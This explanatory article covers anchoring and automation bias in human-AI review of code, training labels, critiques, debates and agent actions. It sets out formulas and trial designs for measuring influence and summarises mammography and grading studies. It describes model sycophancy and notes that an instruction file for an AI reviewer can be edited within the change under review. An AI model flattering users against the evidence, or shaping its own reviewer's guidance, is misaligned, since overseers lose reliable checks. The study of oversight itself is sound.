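# Anchoring and order effects when humans and AI models review each other's work

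## How one reviewer's verdict reaches another

Anchoring is the tendency of a judgement to move towards a number or opinion the judge has already seen. Psychologists have studied it in people for half a century, mostly with numbers. It now matters in AI because people and AI models review a great deal of work together. A model scores an answer and a person checks the score, or a person forms a view and asks a model for a second opinion. Organisations pay for a second review in the hope that it will catch what the first missed, but it may catch less if the second reviewer has already seen the first verdict.

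An engineer on a software team opens a pull request, which is a request to merge a change into the shared code. A language model reads the change and marks it safe. Another engineer sees the mark, reads through the change and approves it. The record now contains two approvals, whether the second engineer looked for bugs as hard as ever or mostly adopted the model's answer.

GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) that every review by Copilot, its AI assistant, now includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve. The assessment doesn't count towards the approvals a project requires for merging, but administrators can let Copilot submit an approval that does. According to GitHub's documentation, a Copilot review usually takes less than 30 seconds, so where reviews start automatically, the model's verdict will often appear before any colleague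 opens the pull request.

A human reviewer's verdict can also reach a model. Suppose an engineer reads a code change, decides it is all right, and types to a chatbot, "Looks fine to me, can you check it?" The engineer's verdict is now part of the model's input, and the model produces its answer from both the verdict and the code. Code-review tools close some of these routes and leave others open. On GitHub, people can see each other's replies to Copilot's comments, but Copilot cannot. Copilot does read instruction files, in which a team can explain which patterns are intentional and which parts need closer scrutiny. It reads these files from the branch that contains the change under review, so an engineer submitting a change can, in good faith, also edit the guidance Copilot will use to review it.

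In both versions, each party is a reviewer, meaning a person or model that judges a piece of work. They are called human reviewers and model reviewers where the difference matters.

### Where people and models review each other

Much of this reviewing belongs to scalable oversight, which Google DeepMind calls amplified oversight. The term covers methods of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check unaided, usually with help from other AI systems. The work may be too difficult for people to check, or there may be too much of it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes a 2022 definition by Bowman and colleagues that focuses on difficulty, describing systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of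 their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume to overwhelm human reviewers long before the content passes expert understanding. They know of no documented case of a leading lab using the formal protocols of scalable oversight in production. But OpenAI runs ordinary model review on all its internal pull requests, according to a talk by the company's Trębacz, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*.

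People and models commonly judge each other's work at five points besides code review, and these points differ a good deal in what each party sees of the other's verdict.

The most familiar route is rating outputs for training. People score a model's answers, or pick the better of two. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the original model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The human rater sees only an answer, without a separate verdict on it, though a confidently stated answer already implies that it is right. Raters influence the model slowly, through the accumulated effect of many ratings. If they favour answers that match their own beliefs, training rewards the model for agreeing with them. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) suggest in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that this is one way models come to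 flatter the people they answer.

Human rating is slow and expensive, so developers give much of it to a model judge (a language model prompted to score, compare or approve work) and have people check a sample of its labels. If the screen shows the model's score beside the answer, the human checker knows the model's verdict before forming one. Developers can avoid this by hiding the score and comparing the two labels after the checker has labeled the answer. Shah and colleagues also describe schemes in which people and models each rate every example and the developer combines the labels, and schemes in which a rule assigns each example to either a person or a model. Neither kind requires reviewers to see each other's labels.

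A person may instead read a model's critique, which lists the flaws the model has found in a piece of work, and so see a negative verdict together with the reasons for it. Shah and colleagues give the example of a legal contract of several thousand pages, too long for lawyers to check at reasonable cost. A second model points to a flaw in a few lines, and a person can quickly judge whether those lines are really at fault. This saves a lot of reading, but a person who reads only those lines also accepts the model's implied verdict that the other pages have no flaws.

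In a debate, two copies of a model argue against each other in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. The judge sees two opposed verdicts with arguments attached and, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), assesses the arguments rather than the underlying task. The debaters do not know the judge's decision while they argue. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that opposed verdicts can cancel each other's anchoring effect only if the judge does not know which answer the model under review actually favours. In real settings, the judge may well have seen that answer already or be able to guess it.

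The last case is human approval of actions proposed by an agent, a model that does things such as running commands on a computer. The human reviewer sees a proposed command, and the proposal itself implies that the command is sensible. OpenAI describes a coding agent that needs the user's authorisation for actions outside set limits, and observes that users approve some commands without fully understanding the consequences, through fatigue, lack of expertise or both. Other products rely less on human approval. In Claude Code, an automated check now reviews actions by default on several plans, and the product returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says the check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the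 agent's own explanations. The agent therefore cannot argue its case to the model reviewer, but the reviewer still sees the user's opinions.

One reviewer's judgement can also reach another without being labelled as a verdict. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which one tool in a chain of AI tools links a small interface change to the wrong issue in the team's tracker, and the change's author accepts the link without checking. Later tools then use that issue to summarise the change and assign reviewers with the wrong expertise. The human reviewers therefore start with a summary based on a mistaken judgement about what the change is for.

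### Anchors and the biases around them

An anchor is a verdict, score or opinion that a reviewer sees before judging and that pulls the judgement towards it. In the classic demonstration, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1974, *Judgment under Uncertainty*) asked people to estimate quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. For each quantity, they first spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the true figure was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% in the group that received the number 10 and 45% in the group that received 65. This 20-point difference was a bit more than a third of the 55-point difference between the arbitrary starting numbers. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

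One explanation for anchoring is that people start from the number they have and adjust it, but stop too soon. The source of the number does not seem to matter much. Röseler et al. (2022) give an example in which the anchor is the last two digits of a phone number.

A reviewer's verdict can be evidence, unlike the number on a wheel of fortune. The wheel's number carries no information about the United Nations, so any movement towards it is bias. But if a model is usually right about which code changes are safe, its verdict of "safe" should make an engineer more confident. Anchoring bias is therefore movement towards an anchor beyond what its value as evidence justifies. We can calculate the justified movement from how accurate each party is. Without that calculation, a reviewer's change of verdict after seeing another one is little evidence of bias.

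The same caution applies to terms that describe outcomes. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. An engineer who follows generally good advice will sometimes make an error as a result, and by this definition that is over-reliance even if following the advice was the best policy available.

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output and look less hard for evidence against it. Anchoring is not specific to machines, and its definition doesn't include this weaker search for evidence. A participant who sees a number on a wheel of fortune has an estimate to adjust but no evidence to neglect, whereas an engineer who has seen a model's verdict of "safe" can skip the file that contains the bug. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act names automation bias and requires that people who oversee high-risk AI systems be able to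 remain aware of their possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output.

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user's view against the evidence, is roughly the counterpart of automation bias in people. Suppose an engineer writes "looks fine to me" and the model, which would otherwise have flagged a bug, answers that the change is safe. If the engineer is an expert on that code, some shift towards their view may be reasonable. It is sycophancy when the model gives way even though the evidence in front of it points to the bug. Automation bias differs in that it is partly a failure to look, while a model that has read the whole change can still give the answer its user seems to want.

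The remaining two terms concern order. In another experiment from *Judgment under Uncertainty*, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students apparently made their own anchor from the first few multiplications, which gave a larger number when the sequence started with 8.

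The order in which items are reviewed can affect judgement in two ways. A position effect is a change in judgement caused by an item's place in the order, as when a judge comparing two answers tends to prefer the first, regardless of which is better. A serial effect is a change caused by the item or rating just before it, as when a decent essay gets a lower mark because it followed a brilliant one. The two need different remedies, because showing a pair of answers in both orders exposes a preference for the first but does not stop one essay from affecting the next one's mark. Both effects can occur in a reviewer who never learns anyone else's opinion, so hiding other reviewers' verdicts does not remove them.

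### Lost accuracy and lost independence

People who object that one reviewer has influenced another often conflate two complaints. The first is that the engineer's verdict may be less accurate than it would have been if the engineer hadn't seen the model's. The second is that the engineer's verdict, however accurate, may no longer be an independent check on the model's.

Seeing the model's verdict can make an engineer more accurate but cause the pair to miss more bugs, as an invented example shows. Suppose the model misses 10% of serious bugs in code changes, and the engineer, working alone, misses 20%. The team merges a change only if both approve it. If their misses are independent, about 2% of the bugs get past both reviewers (10% of 20%). Now suppose the engineer sees the model's verdict and adopts it. The engineer then misses only 10% of the bugs, but the pair also misses 10%, five times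 as many as before.

In this example, an engineer who knows that the model is better at finding bugs, and who wants only to be right, does well to follow it. The team's mistake is to count the engineer's approval as a further check when it repeats the model's. Contamination is the influence of one reviewer's verdict on another verdict that is then counted as an independent check, whether or not the influence was reasonable. If the team records the engineer's approval as "agreed after seeing the model's review" and gives it no weight as a separate check, there is no contamination, even though the model influenced the engineer.

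A design can therefore fix one problem without fixing the other. Training the engineer to give the model's verdict the weight it deserves would remove anchoring bias, but the engineer's approval would still not be independent. Blind review, which hides the other party's verdict throughout, removes the contamination and brings the pair back to 2 misses in 100, but the engineer alone again misses 20. If the engineer has the final say and nobody looks at the model's verdict again, hiding it doubles the number of bugs that get through. A team can try to get both benefits by asking the engineer to record a verdict before seeing the model's, then allowing a revision on the record, a procedure known as commit-then-reveal.

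The figure of 2 in 100 is also optimistic, because it holds only if the person's misses are unrelated to the model's. A misleading comment in the code can fool both, even if neither has seen the other's verdict. Keeping verdicts apart removes only one of several causes of shared mistakes.

Lost independence is easy to overlook, partly because agreement is reassuring. Tversky and Kahneman observed that people are more confident in a prediction when its inputs agree, and that inputs agree most often when they are redundant, meaning that they largely repeat one another. Two approvals on a pull request can therefore look most convincing when one reviewer has copied the other. Yet for inputs of a given quality, independent ones allow a more accurate prediction.

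Article 14 of the AI Act handles the two complaints separately. Its passage on automation bias concerns the quality of one person's judgement. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, the article also requires two people to verify an identification separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some uses in policing, migration and border control. One overseer could not satisfy that rule alone, even if fully aware of automation bias, and having a colleague countersign the overseer's decision would not satisfy it either.

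## Measuring how far a verdict has been influenced

A log of past reviews rarely shows whether the second reviewer copied the first. To find out, a team has to run an experiment that randomly assigns which reviewers see the model's verdict and includes cases where that verdict is wrong.

### A trial with planted wrong verdicts

Suppose the team has 200 old code changes and knows which of them contained a serious bug. It runs the model on all 200 and stores the verdicts. It then makes sure that a known share of them, say 30%, are wrong, either by picking changes the model misjudged or by flipping some correct verdicts. The team uses these planted wrong verdicts to measure how often reviewers follow a wrong verdict they are shown. For each change, a random draw decides whether the engineer sees the stored verdict or works without it. The team keeps the hidden verdicts too, because it needs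 to know whether the model was right about the changes that engineers reviewed alone.

The team should then compare accuracy separately for right and wrong verdicts. Suppose the model is right on 70% of changes, and engineers who can't see its verdict are also right 70% of the time, whether or not the model is. When they see the verdict, they are right on 85% of the changes where it is correct and on 35% of those where it is wrong. Their overall accuracy is still 70% (0.7 × 85 + 0.3 × 35). Showing the verdict halved the engineers' chance of catching a mistake by the model, but someone who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that it had no effect.

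In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues asked 479 people to predict from school records whether students would pass a class. People who worked alone were right 61.9% of the time, and people in one of the groups that saw an AI's prediction were right 61.0% of the time. But on items where the AI was wrong and had low confidence, people who worked alone were right 61.8% of the time and those who saw its prediction were right 37.5% of the time, even though both groups had 25 seconds for each of those items.

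Raw agreement with the model is also a poor measure of influence, because two reviewers often agree without influencing each other. In a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found 93 cases in which a pathologist's assisted diagnosis matched a wrong AI output. In 81 of them, the pathologist had already been wrong without the AI. In the other 12, the pathologist changed a correct diagnosis to an incorrect one, so counting all 93 matches would have overstated the harm almost eightfold.

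The planted verdicts should include both false "bug" verdicts, which test whether the engineer accepts a claim they could check, and false "safe" verdicts, which test whether the engineer stops looking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared military cadets with the general public, acknowledges that its design captured only the first kind of error, following incorrect information from an AI.

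One weakness of randomising item by item is that it assumes seeing a verdict on one change has no effect on how the engineer reviews the next, but people learn to trust or ignore a tool as they use it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, show that such learning biases the result, and found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with it. They propose randomising reviewers instead, so that some always see the verdict, some never do, and the rest start or stop seeing it partway through. Comparing late starters with people who have seen verdicts all along isolates the habituation effect, the part of the influence that comes from repeated exposure. People who stop partway show whether their unaided judgement has got worse. This design needs more reviewers, so a small team may have to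 settle for two groups, one that always sees the verdict and one that never does.

### Formulas for yes-or-no verdicts

Most measures of influence require the reviewer to judge each item twice, before and after seeing the verdict. Of the 22 experiments reviewed by Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 worked this way. The switch rate is then simple to define, here as in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023):

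Switch rate = (changes to the model's verdict) / (first judgements that differed from it)

It measures how much reviewers move, without regard to whether they should. The two error rates bring in the truth:

Over-reliance rate = (wrong verdicts followed) / (wrong verdicts shown)

Under-reliance rate = (right verdicts rejected) / (right verdicts shown)

These still mix influence with coincidence. An engineer who misses a bug, sees a wrong "safe" and sticks to "safe" adds to the over-reliance rate although the model changed nothing. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore drop every item on which the first judgement already matched the advice. From the remaining items they calculate a pair of measures:

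Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = (first judgement wrong, advice right, final judgement right) / (first judgement wrong, advice right)

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = (first judgement right, advice wrong, final judgement right) / (first judgement right, advice wrong)

A reviewer who always switches scores 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR, and one who never switches scores the reverse, so neither score means much alone. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples raised RAIR and lowered RSR, so reporting only RAIR would have shown an improvement.

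On a yes-or-no question, RAIR is how often reviewers switch when the advice is right, and 1 minus RSR is how often they switch when it is wrong. If the two are equal, the reviewers cannot tell good advice from bad. Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and half of the advice shown was wrong. Without explanations, RAIR was 29.6% and RSR 71.9%. Participants therefore switched 30% of the time when the advice was right and 28% when it was wrong, so they hardly discriminated between the two, although Schemmer and colleagues interpret the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. With explanations (highlighted words that had influenced the AI), the rates were 39% and 31%, a modest improvement.

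The same comparison shows a large effect in a fact-checking experiment. He, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance*, gave 233 people ten claims to check, with an AI that was wrong about three of them. One group saw only the AI's final verdict, and another also saw the steps behind it. Agreement with the AI was similar, at 80% in the first group and 83% in the second, but the groups differed in when they switched. People who saw only the verdict switched 60% of the time when the verdict was right and 27% when it was wrong. For people who also saw the steps, the rates were 54% and 53%.

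The rate at which wrong advice overturns correct judgments depends on which cases are included in the denominator. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. They report an automation bias rate of 7%, the share of all 560 assisted estimates in which wrong AI advice overturned a correct first assessment. But this can happen only when the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong. If a quarter of the estimates met that condition, the experts would have followed the wrong advice in 28% of those cases.

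### Weight on advice

When the verdict is a score, reviewers can move part of the way towards it. Judge-advisor research, a line of psychology experiments in which one person makes an estimate, receives advice and then revises the estimate, measures this with the weight on advice:

Weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If an engineer first rates the risk of a code change at 40 out of 100, sees the model's rating of 80 and then settles on 60, the engineer has moved 20 of the 40 points towards the model's rating. The weight given to the advice is therefore 20/40, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the engineer ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the engineer adopted it.

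The ratio is unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the engineer starts at 50, sees 51 and ends at 55, the weight is 5, and if the first estimate equals the advice, the weight is undefined. Researchers often clip values to between 0 and 1, which can distort the average. Rosbach and colleagues instead recommend a regression that predicts the final estimate from the first estimate and the advice, though it is hard to separate their effects when the two are closely correlated. Researchers also need to state how they count people who never revise. In an experiment on pension portfolios, *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) found a mean weight of 0.51 among people who changed their portfolio and 0.41 once the 77 who did not were counted as zeros.

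If the reviewer's own estimate and the advice are both unbiased and their errors are independent, the right weight to give the advice depends on their relative precision, where precision is one divided by the variance of the errors. When the advice is *r* times as precise as the reviewer's estimate, the best weight is *r*/(1 + *r*), which is half for equally precise advice and three quarters for advice three times as precise. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) uses this relation to infer from people's revisions how precise they believe the advice to be. A team with records of past errors can instead use it to calculate the justified weight and count only the excess as anchoring bias.

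In Rosbach and colleagues' regression, the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the pathologist's own, and they take this as confirmation of anchoring bias. They did not compare that influence with the weight that would have been rational, although they cite a rule of thumb that giving independent, well-meant advice a weight of about 50% is generally rational. By that standard, the pathologists gave the AI's estimate about the right weight.

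### Testing a model reviewer

A model reviewer is a better experimental subject than a person in one respect, because it can judge the same item twice without remembering the first time. Rosbach and colleagues had to wait two weeks for their pathologists to forget the images, whereas researchers testing a model can open a new conversation for each run.

The two prompts should be identical except for the anchor. One contains the code change and the instructions, and the other adds a comment such as "Looks fine to me" or, as in experiments on model judges, an earlier score. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, the team repeats each version, say 20 times. If the model flags the bug in 16 runs without the anchor and in 9 runs with it, the anchor has lowered the detection rate on this item from 80% to 45%. The team then averages the differences over many items, since 20 runs on one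 bug are little evidence about other bugs.

A third version with a correct anchor, "I think there's a bug in the date handling", shows whether the model also gains from good information. When a judge compares two answers, the team should keep them in the same order in every version, or use both orders each time, so that a preference for the first answer isn't mistaken for anchoring. The team should also check the rest of the input for the engineer's opinion, because a code comment or instruction file that contains it would put an anchor in the supposedly clean version too.

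Challenging a model after it has answered is a different test. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), an agent that has already stated a position receives a falsified finding and must revise or defend that position. The result applies when a model sees a contrary verdict later in the same conversation. It does not show what the model would have concluded if the verdict had been in the prompt from the start, which is more common in code review.

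### How much deference is justified

Suppose a reviewer is right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question and a model 85% of the time, with independent errors. In 100 items, the possible combinations come out like this:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer right | 59.5 | 10.5 |
| Reviewer wrong | 25.5 | 4.5 |

The reviewer and the model disagree on 36 of the 100 items (25.5 + 10.5), and the model is right on 25.5 of these, or about 71%. A reviewer who knows only these averages should therefore switch to the model's verdict whenever they disagree. This raises the reviewer's accuracy from 70% to 85%, and it isn't anchoring bias.

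The calculation doesn't really depend on independence. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one party is right whenever they disagree, so the model's share of those cases is always

½ + (model's accuracy − reviewer's accuracy) / (2 × disagreement rate)

On average, the more accurate party is right more often when the two disagree, regardless of how their errors are related. All three quantities come directly from the part of the trial in which verdicts were hidden.

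But the reviewer who always switches catches none of the model's 15 errors. Working independently, the same reviewer would have marked 10.5 of them. The reviewer would also have objected to 25.5 correct verdicts, and somebody would have had to sort out all 36 disagreements.

Reviewers usually also have some sense of how likely they are to be right in a particular case, since some bugs are obvious and some changes are baffling. If the errors are independent and the reviewer's confidence is well calibrated, a reviewer who disagrees with the model should switch only when confidence in their own answer is below the model's accuracy. If an engineer is 95% sure of a bug and the 85% accurate model's verdict is "safe", the chance that the model is right is only about 23% (0.05 × 0.85 against 0.95 × 0.15). An engineer who regularly switches in such cases is giving the verdict more weight than it deserves.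 To detect this, a trial has to record confidence along with the first judgement, not just agreement.

### Is following AI advice a bias?

Collins (2025) argues in the blog post *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* that much of what researchers call anchoring on AI is sensible use of information. The post's main example is the work of Rastogi and colleagues, who told participants that the AI was 85% accurate and chose 15 training items on which this was true. In the experiment with 479 people, the AI's accuracy on the test items was about 60%. Collins is reluctant to call people biased for acting on a figure that the experimenters gave them in order to mislead them.

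People working alone were right 61.9% of the time. When they disagreed with an independent AI that was 85% accurate, they should have expected to be wrong about 78% of the time, so switching was the right policy given what they had been told. But the unaided group disagreed with the real AI on 37.7% of items, and by the formula above, the AI was right on just under 48% of those. Switching therefore had a roughly even chance of being right, which also explains why overall accuracy hardly changed.

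Rastogi and colleagues define anchoring bias precisely. In their model, a person combines prior belief, the evidence in the case and the AI's output, and an exponent β determines how heavily the AI's output counts. A β of 1 gives the output its proper weight, and a higher β means the person is anchored. A person with β = 2 would treat a source that is right 85% of the time as if it were right 97% of the time. However, the experiments measured β only through how often people agreed with the AI, and a person with β = 1 who believes the AI is 97% accurate would agree just as often as the person with β = 2.

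Their smaller experiment, with 47 participants, varied the time allowed per item and planted wrong predictions in eight of the 36 items. Disagreement with the planted errors rose from 48% at 10 seconds to 67% at 25 seconds. Everyone had heard the same false accuracy figure, so that figure alone cannot account for the difference. The result fits the idea that people start from the AI's answer and need time to move away from it. It also fits the possibility that people with more time read more of the student's record and so had better grounds to disagree. Collins notes that the effect barely reaches statistical significance and that the researchers had not preregistered their analysis.

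Rastogi and colleagues defend the inflated figure as realistic, since an AI can do worse in use than it did in testing. That happens in many workplaces, but the inflated figure misinforms people, and the remedy is a better accuracy figure. A trial meant to detect anchoring bias should state the model's true accuracy on the items in the trial, including planted errors. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, point out that when people don't know how a recommendation came about, there is no single correct amount by which to change their beliefs. Inflating the figure is also deception, which experimental economists ban partly because participants who suspect a trick behave differently (Collins 2026, *The AI behind the curtain*).

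He and colleagues show how to avoid the problem. The three wrong verdicts in their study were real errors by the AI, and its resulting accuracy of 70% was close to its 67.7% on the full pool of similar claims. A team that plants errors at roughly the model's real rate can tell reviewers the truth and still observe them working much as they normally would.

Collins goes further and argues that the usual problem is too little anchoring, and there is evidence for this too. PsyPost describes a study in which people judged whether statements were lies with help from an AI that was 90% accurate on its own, yet they reached only 76% accuracy. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, both cadets and the public rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. This is a loss for someone who wants the best single answer, but Collins's objection concerns only the accuracy of one person's judgement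 and does not address contamination.

### How many planted errors a trial needs

In the example above, a reviewer who is right 70% of the time agrees with 30% of the model's wrong verdicts without seeing them. Suppose that showing the verdict raises this to 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs this many wrong verdicts in each group:

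n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 − 0.3)² = 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01 ≈ 353

That means about 353 reviews in which people see a wrong verdict and another 353 in which the stored verdict is wrong but hidden. Each group also reviews items with correct verdicts, so it has to complete nearly 1,200 reviews in total if 30% of verdicts are wrong, and more than 2,300 at the model's natural error rate of 15%.

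Even this number is optimistic, because it treats every review as independent, and some people are more inclined to follow suggestions than others. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* describes a trial by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each read 40 mammograms with AI suggestions. Twelve of each reader's suggestions were deliberately wrong, which gave 324 responses to wrong suggestions. If the correlation between one reader's responses is 0.1, the required number of responses grows by a factor of 1 + (12 − 1) × 0.1, or 2.1. A trial that assigns whole readers to groups would then need about 740 responses per group, or 62 readers who each see 12 wrong suggestions.

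Testing a model reviewer takes far fewer items, because the same model can review each item with and without the anchor. Suppose it reviews each version once, and the anchor changes its verdict from right to wrong on 15% of items and from wrong to right on 5%. The net shift is again 10 points, and the test needs about 7.84 × (0.20 − 0.01) / 0.01 ≈ 150 items.

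## What a model's verdict does to a human reviewer

A trial with planted wrong verdicts shows how often engineers approve a buggy code change that a model has marked "safe", but not why. Perhaps an engineer noticed something odd and became less sure that the change was safe, but adjusted too little to reject it, which is one form of anchoring. Perhaps the engineer looked for signs that the model was right and found some, since most code contains plenty of lines that look careful. The engineer may never have opened the file with the bug. Or they may have suspected a bug but approved the change anyway, because objecting meant writing it up and defending it to a colleague.

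A remedy for one of these mechanisms may not affect the others. Making the engineer open every file doesn't help if they read each one looking for reassurance, and a warning about bias doesn't make an objection easier to write. Few experiments isolate a single mechanism, but some rule out more mechanisms than others.

### Pilots and process operators

Research on automation bias began with aircraft cockpits and industrial control rooms. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that the participants were 80 student volunteers. Those who had only the instruments outperformed those who also had the computer, which was very reliable but not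 perfect.

This research distinguishes omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it, from commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine although other evidence contradicts it. In code review, a model that wrongly calls code safe can lead to an omission error, while one that reports a nonexistent bug can lead to a commission error.

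In a later experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training people about automation bias reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. A plausible reason is that a wrong instruction gives a trained person something to check, which a missing alert does not. In the same experiment, two-person crews who relied on the same machine made both kinds of error as often as people working alone.

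*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews this research and gives attention the central role. When people do several tasks at once, experts and novices alike shift their attention away from whatever a machine seems to be handling. In process-control experiments, some people looked at the reading that contradicted the machine but failed to take it in.

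### What radiologists look at

Radiologists have since become the most closely studied human reviewers of AI output. In the best-known early experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), radiologists read mammograms with suggested ratings, some of them deliberately wrong. The suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all right. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. No real AI produced the suggestions, as the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out. The right and wrong suggestions also accompanied different mammograms, and the radiologists read every mammogram with a suggestion, so the comparison doesn't show how they would have rated the same cases alone.

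Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Automation bias in action* and also tracked the readers' eye movements. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with a commercial AI tool, which marked any region it gave a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100. The tool's errors were real, but the researchers chose cases so that errors would be common. It missed the cancer in 14 of the 40 cancer cases and marked at least one region in 14 of the 20 cases without cancer.

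Of the 14 cancers the AI had missed, the median reader detected 71% (about ten) without AI and 39% (five or six) with it. The readers' eyes also settled on fewer points per second in these images, 0.44 with AI compared with 0.47 without it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' conclusion that readers searched less when the AI failed to highlight the right area.

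Reduced search probably explains only part of the drop in detection, because the rate of fixations fell by about 6% while detection fell by almost half. Some readers may well have looked at the cancer and judged it harmless because the AI hadn't marked it, much as the process operators looked at a reading without taking it in.

Looking less is not always a mistake. In another eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately. The radiologist Pesapane notes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a week after the study by Taib and colleagues appeared in *Radiology*, the journal published another in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection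 closer to that of breast specialists. Concentrating on the marked areas helps when the marks are in the right places, but it makes radiologists more likely to overlook cancers that the AI misses, which are the cases for which a hospital most needs a second reader.

The readers' results on false alarms are harder to explain, because a false mark ought to make a reader more likely to call a healthy woman back for tests. On the 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. These images were deceptive even without AI, since the median reader wrongly recalled 79% of them unaided. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious region when they worked alone. With AI, only two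 did, although the AI had placed three marks.

Taib and colleagues think that readers glanced at the false marks and dismissed them, and fixations on these cases were indeed slightly shorter. But a reader who ignores a false mark should do about as well as without it, so dismissal alone doesn't explain why readers did better. The AI's low scores may have contributed. In the example, it scored its three marks at 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, which a reader could take to mean that cancer was unlikely. If so, readers were following the AI on these cases too.

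The order of the two rounds is another possible cause. The unaided round always came first, so anything that made readers recall fewer women the second time would have lowered sensitivity and raised specificity, which is the pattern Taib and colleagues found. This could explain some of the 32-point fall in sensitivity. However, the readers' eye movements changed only on cases where the AI was wrong, and a general change of habit should have affected them on all cases. A comparison group that read the cases unaided both times would have shown whether the order had an effect.

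### Grades that stay close to the suggestion

Reduced search is a less likely explanation when the evidence is short and already on the screen. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 teachers in Greece one student exercise each, with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. A list beside it showed which of the student's five answers were right. The suggestion was too harsh for teachers who saw work with four right answers, which deserved an 8, and too lenient for those who saw work with one right answer, which deserved a 2. The researchers randomised which work each teacher saw and whether they attributed the 5 to a colleague or an AI.

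The teachers could work out the fair grade by counting, yet many gave a lower one. Their grades missed the fair grade by an average of 1.39 points when the harsh 5 came from a colleague, nearly half of the 5's own three-point error, and by 1.59 points when it came from an AI. The paper's headline figure, a 22% larger gap under the AI label, comes from a regression that adjusts for differences between the teachers and puts the effect at 0.30 points. The raw difference is 0.20 points, or about 14%.

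When the grade shown was a lenient 5, teachers' grades differed from the fair grade by 1.93 points if it was attributed to a colleague and 1.81 if it was attributed to the AI. This difference was not significant, but the confidence interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. In a statistical model that combined both groups, the label mattered more when the grade was harsh.

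Adjusting too little from the suggested grade would produce grades partway between the suggestion and the right answer. Such grades don't prove that this happened, because every teacher saw a suggested grade, with no comparison group. A teacher who can't bring themselves to give anyone a 2 would miss the fair grade even without an anchor. The experiment does isolate the extra effect of attributing the same wrong grade to a machine.

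To explain why this matters only for harsh grades, Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers take severity as a sign of competence, and their analysis attributes most of the effect to how able the teachers thought the grader was. This explanation is shaky. The teachers rated the grader only after giving their own grade, so they may have chosen their ratings partly to justify that grade. They also rated the AI as less able than the colleague on average, for both harsh and lenient grades, so perceived ability doesn't easily explain why they would defer to the AI.

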